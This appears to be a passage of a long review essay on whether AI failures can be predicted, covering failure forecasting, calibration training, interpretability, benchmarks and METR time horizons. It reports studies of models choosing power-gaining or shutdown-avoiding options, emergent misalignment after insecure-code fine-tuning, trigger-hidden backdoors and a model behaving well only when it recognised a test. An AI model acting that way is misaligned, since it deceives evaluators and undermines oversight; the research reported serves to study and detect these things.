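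| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These results count against the claim that failures are unpredictable. The statistical model uses only 19 ratings of a question, not its text, and still did much better than chance on benchmarks it was not trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, it also did better than a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. The statistical model took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model.

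But a score of 0.75 means that the estimates rank one pair in four in the wrong order. A company could use such estimates to send difficult requests to a stronger model, or to forecast how many of a thousand requests will fail, but not to certify that a particular request is safe.

The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 is another case of distribution shift, here affecting the predictor. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in their data, since the 20 benchmarks don't cover all combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough for the best models. They expect broader data to eliminate the drop, which is plausible but untested. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which developers now favour. Very few of the questions required a system to act over many steps, so we can learn little about agents from these results.

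Another kind of outside model predicts a language model's choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability a language model seemed to assign to a statement, then used it to predict the model's decisions, such as whether it would accept a bet at given odds. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models when the questions came in a new framing and from a new domain, but were much less accurate for weaker models. We would not expect capable models to be more predictable if brittleness made all behaviour erratic. However, these predictions don't show whether a choice is a mistake.

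### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are so rare that a test may not include any. A developer might try 1,000 requests before release, while the product receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurred.

Their method relies on models choosing words partly at random. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once. A single trial would almost certainly record a refusal, but the request still has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate this for every test request, either by repeating the request many times or by reading the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model.

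As the number of requests grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, to estimate how fast. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and fit a straight line to

score = −log(−log *p*)

where *p* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to the number expected in use.

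Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 0.01, which is the square root of 0.0001. If the line holds, every further tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the probability to its square root again.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
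| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 32% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 56% |

A test of 1,000 requests could easily record no failures in this case, yet the forecast is that a million requests would include one that causes a failure more than half the time. Failure can also become likely when every request carries only a small risk. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

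To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. That margin is wide, because a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

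Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with complete responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose options that gained it power or avoided a shutdown. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not reflect what it would do when it can act freely.

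The method assumes that test requests are of the same kind as those in use, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, because each elicitation probability is for a specific behaviour. Within these limits, developers can estimate how often a rare failure will occur before anyone has seen it, which the critics' argument tends to leave out.

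### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

The most convenient warning of a failure would come from the model itself, since it is present for every task. The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct. Two others are to measure how much probability it gives to the words it chooses, and to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning.

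None of these is reliable by default. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, agents' own ratings were mostly poor at identifying the tasks they had failed. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) cites work in which models couldn't estimate a problem's difficulty when asked directly.

Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly, though. One recent method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, asks for an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It then gives a reward of

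correctness − (correctness − *q*)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 0.7, its expected reward is 0.49. If it claims to be certain, its expected reward is only 0.40. The honest figure always does best, and the model still gains by answering correctly. A user can then set a threshold and ignore answers below it.

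An agent with a confidence score still has to decide what to do when it is unsure. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to make this decision. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value *c* for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change. If *c* is 0.8, for example, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%.

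The obvious way to train on this reward often failed. In some experiments, models learned to take the fallback every time and stopped attempting the task. Standard training reinforces the more successful of a model's own attempts, so a model that almost never tries provides almost nothing to reinforce. Arora and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error))

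The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the first term heavily penalizes a model that always gives up, and both terms heavily penalize one that always makes errors. This rewards the model for solving problems as well as for being cautious.

On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters had an error rate of 79.1% when prompted to always attempt an answer. When it was prompted to be cautious, the rate was 8.9%, and it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems. It mostly gave up on problems it would have got wrong, so it must have had some information about its own limits.

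These figures also show that the model was far from knowing its limits well. Its success rate was at most 21% without caution, and so at most about 18% with it. Since it still answered 8.9% of problems incorrectly with caution, at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. With *c* at 0.8, it should have answered only when it was more than 80% sure, so it was still attempting problems it should have skipped.

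Some of the caution carried over to new subjects. With the most cautious prompt, the model trained on mathematics abstained more accurately than a standard model of the same size on unanswerable or underspecified questions from medicine, history and other fields. In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, rewarding a safe fallback reduced errors from 17% to 6% and raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%. The model trained without that reward made most of its errors late in the game, when it had nothing to gain by playing safe.

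This is good evidence that overconfidence depends partly on training, and it weakens the view that a network can't tell when a task is beyond its ability. But Arora and colleagues trained small models and didn't test coding agents or long tasks. Their method also needs a program that can detect success and error during training, and such a program may not exist for misread instructions.

### Whether larger models are blinder to their own errors

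Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that the problem gets worse as models grow. This single-author study used open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. He asked them for long factual answers, checked each claim, and compared their word probabilities with those of a stronger model to see where the two disagreed.

After a model made its first false claim, its uncertainty rose and then fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Chakrabarti concludes that after a model makes a false statement, it continues fluently from it and its uncertainty stops reflecting the error. A detector that compares the meanings of repeated answers also gave a weaker signal for false claims that immediately followed another false claim.

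The mechanism is plausible, and it matches the way models in long conversations build on their own mistakes. Chakrabarti also suppressed words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, which reduced later false claims by 35% to 74%. But the title overstates the results. On one test, the smallest Qwen model's error rate rose from 63% of its claims at the start of an answer to about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%.

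The small model's error rate therefore rose from 63% to about 72%, while the large model's rose from 11% to about 28%. The large model deteriorated more, but it was much more accurate throughout.

There is even less evidence that the detector's signal drops more on follow-on false claims in larger models. The drop was 28% for the smallest model in that comparison and 34% for the largest, which had only 8 billion parameters. This difference is a reason to test larger models, but it is too little evidence to establish a trend that would apply to them.

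### Unpredictable in principle, or only to some observers

A language model run twice with the same input and the same random numbers will produce the same output, apart from small differences caused by how the hardware rounds its calculations. So in principle, anyone with a copy could foresee a failure by running the model first. Developers do something similar when they test an agent in a simulated environment.

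However, this requires the exact input. An agent's input includes web pages, error messages and replies from people, none of which exist yet when somebody decides whether to trust the agent. Most of the unpredictability therefore comes from not knowing which situations the agent will meet and having no reliable shortcut for working out how it will respond to each. Random sampling adds some more, but its effects are easy to estimate by repeating the task.

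The critics' third step is that brittle systems fail where the people who rely on them don't expect it. This is well supported for ordinary users, but an engineer with enough past results can do better. The engineer can forecast how often a system will fail on familiar kinds of work and identify, with moderate accuracy, which requests are riskiest. Training can also make a model more likely to stop. None of these methods comes close to identifying every failure, and they don't help users who lack access to them.

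Failures are still hardest to predict in new situations. ADeLe's predictions were least accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on future requests resembling past ones. More data may make more situations familiar, but agents are useful largely because people can give them work that nobody has tried before.

New kinds of failure are a separate problem that more data of the same sort wouldn't solve, because every method here needs someone to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. OpenAI could have estimated how often its model would post results outside Slack only if somebody had thought to check for that. The critics are right that failures nobody has thought of can't be anticipated. For those, trust has to rest on the other condition in step 4, a limit on the damage.

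## Evidence from inside the models

A model that correctly names a state's capital may have worked out which state the question is about, or it may have memorised a similar sentence, and the answer would be the same either way. Asking more questions can make one explanation less likely, but a large enough collection of shortcuts could account for any set of correct answers. The first step in the critics' argument is a claim about what happens inside the network, so researchers have looked there for understanding in the representational sense.

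As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces activations, a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with a concept. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that is high when the concept is present and low otherwise. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the pattern and let the model continue. If the answer changes in the way they would expect from changing the concept, the pattern helped produce the original answer.

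### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which doesn't mention Texas, and it answered "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the network with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to one recognisable concept. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They then tested this account on the original model:

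- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model named the capitals of other states.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

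A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", because such a link contains no intermediate representation of Texas to replace. Marcus said that models have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat, but this model had something that stood for Texas, and it affected the answer as a representation of Texas should.

But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped the intermediate step, and both routes contributed to the answer. A model can therefore reason and use surface associations at the same time. They say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The example shows that this kind of reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

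Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide some rates. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over many positions in a thousand texts. This measures how a small change at that layer typically affects the end of the computation. Applying *J* to an activation, followed by the model's normal output step, gives a ranked list of words.

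For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activation alone. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

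Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly, since it covers only concepts that a single token can name.

Anthropic studied its own models, but some support comes from elsewhere. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) used similar interventions on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both open models, and found that the two models solved logic problems in surprisingly similar ways. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

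### What an instruction changes

Gurnee and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The instruction didn't affect the copied text, but "orange" topped the lens's list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, it started a calculation that the output didn't reveal, with the lens showing "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

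Instructions to ignore something worked less well. The unwanted concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. "Don't think about" suppressed it less than "ignore" did. A model may need to represent a forbidden action to avoid it, so this isn't necessarily a problem for prohibitions.

If a model's activations carry an instruction, they might also show whether the model will follow it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, trained probes to predict this. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5. On new types of instruction, they did little better than guessing. So the probes had picked up signals of compliance that worked only for the types of instruction they were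 trained on.

Heo and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction that predicted success, which improved compliance slightly. The direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. This partly supports the critics, since phrasing shouldn't much affect a system that understands the request well.

Later studies find a loose connection between how models represent instructions and whether they follow them. *Representations in Motion* (2026) looked for the internal pattern that goes with an instruction, such as an instruction to lie. The pattern was noisier in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that followed that instruction less accurately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counted a model as following an instruction if it gave the right type of answer, even a wrong one such as Sydney for Australia's capital. Most models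 did this more than half the time on most tasks, and the study infers that they can represent the instructions. That threshold is lenient, since a model that fails two times in five would pass it.

Long reasoning makes such signals harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested whether a model's activations before it began to answer could predict whether it would get a question right. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe scored only 0.64 on one version of this test, while a more flexible probe scored 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. But the flexible probe was worse than the linear one at predicting how often the model would succeed, so it isn't a general solution.

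### Predicting orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could predict the motion of the planets without this law because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also solved problems that Kepler's rules didn't cover.

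They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best described its outputs. Newton's law says that

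*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost some other details of the board. The researchers also cite two studies of networks' internal computations, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that found "bags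 of heuristics" and no coherent model of the task.

This is strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the rule a scientist would want. But the force test may have been too hard. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so a network given only positions has little information about the force. That wouldn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

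Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It learned only a rough map of space from the data, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity. Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well linear probes could read the quantities in each theory, with 1 as a perfect score.

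| Past positions visible | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions represented the ellipse, and one given only two represented the force. Neither representation looks like a bag of heuristics. The ellipse also suited the task better because it gave more accurate long-range predictions. What each network learned depended on how its designers presented the problem, as with Marcus's network that couldn't copy a 1.

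Liu and colleagues still agree that good prediction is not enough to show understanding, and they had to choose the settings with Newton's physics in mind. Their results also give the critics some support on scaling. In a simplified version of the task, using more than about eight numbers to represent each token didn't help further, while using fewer tokens helped a great deal. But these networks were small and trained on one kind of data, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to a model trained on most of the written record.

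### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found a network that generalised far too much, whereas critics usually complain that networks generalise too little. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that weren't disclosed to the user. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice.

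The researchers first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025. In that version, *Emergent Misalignment*, they also changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. The model's answers still contained insecure code, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The cause was apparently what the code implied about whoever would write it for an unsuspecting user. That property is fairly abstract, and a network that had learned only the surface of its examples would not be expected to carry it over to questions about philosophy.

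There are several competing explanations for how this happens. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes research in which separate training runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. A general solution was more stable and fitted the training data better than one confined to the narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training, which would not require the model to learn a new concept of bad behaviour.

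*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the basic effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the model could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

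The measurements are also rough. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common scoring method in which a language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the resulting misalignment rates depend on the judge, the thresholds and a small set of questions. They tested 8 open models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

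The experiment with the security class is good evidence that training can change something more general than a coding habit, but it doesn't establish that the model has a single internal concept of bad behaviour. Intelligibberish also describes a survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict the broad effect, so deeper generalisation can itself cause surprising failures.

### A concept the model has but doesn't use

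The same researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models showed the broad misalignment only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested them without knowing the trigger would have seen good behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues give another example of how much context matters. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Across eight passages, the "Spanish" pattern was about equally common in both kinds of task, but it controlled only what the model reported about the language, not which language it wrote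 in.

The model handled line lengths in a similar way. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, but after the researchers altered the relevant number patterns, it answered 65. The same alteration did not change where it ended lines when it continued the text, so it must have tracked the length in some other way.

This suggests one way Potemkin understanding could arise. If a model explains a rule through one set of representations and acts through another, a correct explanation is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. The experiments were about languages and line lengths, so it is still unclear whether the same split exists for a rule such as "ask before deleting anything".

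A split of this kind needn't be permanent. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding patterns undid most of the improvement, so in this case the concepts did affect what the model did.

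During safety tests, the lens also sometimes displayed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model could behave harmfully in ways it had not before. Its good behaviour had depended partly on a concept that would be absent in real use. A concept inside a model is therefore a reason to trust the model only if it governs the model's actions where people intend to rely on it, and finding the concept with a probe doesn't establish that.

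## Gains in capability and reliability from 2023 to 2026

The fifth step in the critics' argument is that scaling a network widens the range of tasks it can handle but does not make it less brittle. Developers released several generations of models between 2023 and 2026, so we can check whether reliability stayed the same as capability grew.

### Tests that models went on to pass

Some critics think scaled networks lack a particular ability, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The best scores on several hard tests have since risen quickly.

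| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75% (December 2024) | 85% (October 2025) |
| FrontierMath (all levels) | 10% (early 2025) | 25% (October 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest problems) | 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first two rows come from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). OpenAI reported the 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its 2026 model, and the earlier 5% comes from QbitAI. Those two scores are from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, the institute that runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of its problems and in June 2026 issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems.

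ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into games without instructions, and people can solve essentially all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the test because testers ran it with two sets of supporting software, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup, which allows a fair comparison between companies, deletes that reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the games are closed and deterministic, so they lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

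Even 62.7% is strong evidence against the idea that a neural network can't work out the rules of a new game. It is weaker evidence that size alone produces this ability. Bengio and colleagues say that the gains of 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, rather than from larger training runs. This fits what Zhou and colleagues call "shaping up" more than what they call "scaling up".

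A high score also gives little information about the failures that remain. A score of 98% on 43 problems means one miss, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 12% on similar problems. Like any average, the score doesn't show which problems a model will miss or how much harm a miss would do.

Excellence in one field also does not carry over evenly to others. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

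### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to follow progress over a longer period. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, therefore expresses ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times.
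2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The quantity *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and the formula means that every doubling of task length reduces the odds by the same factor. A success rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that each doubling halves the odds and the 50% horizon is four hours. The odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so the 80% horizon is one hour.

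A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore falls between an agent that fails the same tasks every time and one that fails any task at random.

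Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear success criteria. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly.

### Success half the time and four times in five

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In about three years, the 50% horizon grew at least 240-fold and the 80% horizon about 300-fold. Models have therefore become much more likely to succeed on tasks of any given length.

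The two horizons haven't always risen at the same rate, though. In August 2025, a forum commenter in *tdko's shortform* reported that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, while GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 that December, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by seven minutes.

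These 2025 figures come from METR's original task set, while those for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview come from a larger set introduced in January 2026. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, most new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But the margins are wide. Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, so the 16 hours for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit.

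Over a longer period, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

### A constant rate of failure

The relationship between the two horizons may tell us something about how agents fail. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

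P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, we set the formula equal to 0.8 and solve for *t*, which gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of *h* and the 99% horizon about 1/69.

For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Ord largely gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It can be written as

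P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Setting *k* to 1 gives Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to METR's 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon if *k* = 1 | 80% horizon if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 77 s | 36 s |
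| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 44 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min | at least 2 h 25 min |

The constant rate gives overestimates in every row. The falling rate fits GPT-4 and GPT-5 well and is compatible with Mythos Preview, but it still overestimates Opus 4.5. Ord says that model puzzles him because he had expected its *k* to be lower, closer to the human value. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

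The choice of curve makes an even greater difference at high reliability. The 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 is about four minutes if *k* is 1 and about 15 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet on average its 99% horizons are 20 times longer. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and says much useful work depends on them.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent could not reliably score above 99%.

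### What the gap may mean

A low 80% horizon could mean that agents make most of their mistakes early in a task, perhaps when they first interpret the request. But it could also mean that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but it handles half of all tasks badly, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, and the other half well, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 2 hours 50 minutes and its 80% horizon is only 22 minutes. Its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer because most of its successes on long tasks come from the half it handles well. The agent therefore wrongly appears to become more careful as it works.

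The two explanations have different consequences for trust. If the mixture explanation is right, a user who could recognise the second kind of task could rely on the agent for well over an hour of work with a 99% chance of success. If early mistakes occur on every kind of task, choosing tasks wouldn't help.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated runs can help. If the failure rate on a task is constant, succeeding twice is as likely as succeeding once on a version twice as long. Averaged over many tasks, an agent's chance of passing the same one-hour task twice should then equal its chance of passing a two-hour version once. If it passes the one-hour task twice more often than it passes the two-hour version once, the failure rate can't be constant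 or falling.

Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For all five leading models in the older data, the results suggested that it rises, which would fit the worry that agents build on their own errors or lose track of early instructions. But in the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The older result could also arise because tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people.

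Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could help explain why the 80% horizon seemed to stall just below 30 minutes in 2025.

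The 80% horizon also depends on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or an average over all tasks of that length. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which this choice shifts the horizon by about a factor of ten. A few unusually hard short tasks can lower the average a great deal. The typical figure is useful when a task is known to be ordinary, and the average is useful otherwise.

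### Reliability as a delay

If every horizon doubles at the same pace, reliability grows as fast as capability but from a lower base. If the doubling time is four months, about the pace METR has observed since 2024, an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon is about nine months behind it. The 99% horizon is about two years behind the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, and more than three years behind if *k* is 0.6.

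That looks likely to delay high reliability rather than prevent it, but it would still be a serious limit today. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes in the first case and 50 seconds in the second. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet measured the trend at 99%.

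### Measurements from real and open-ended work

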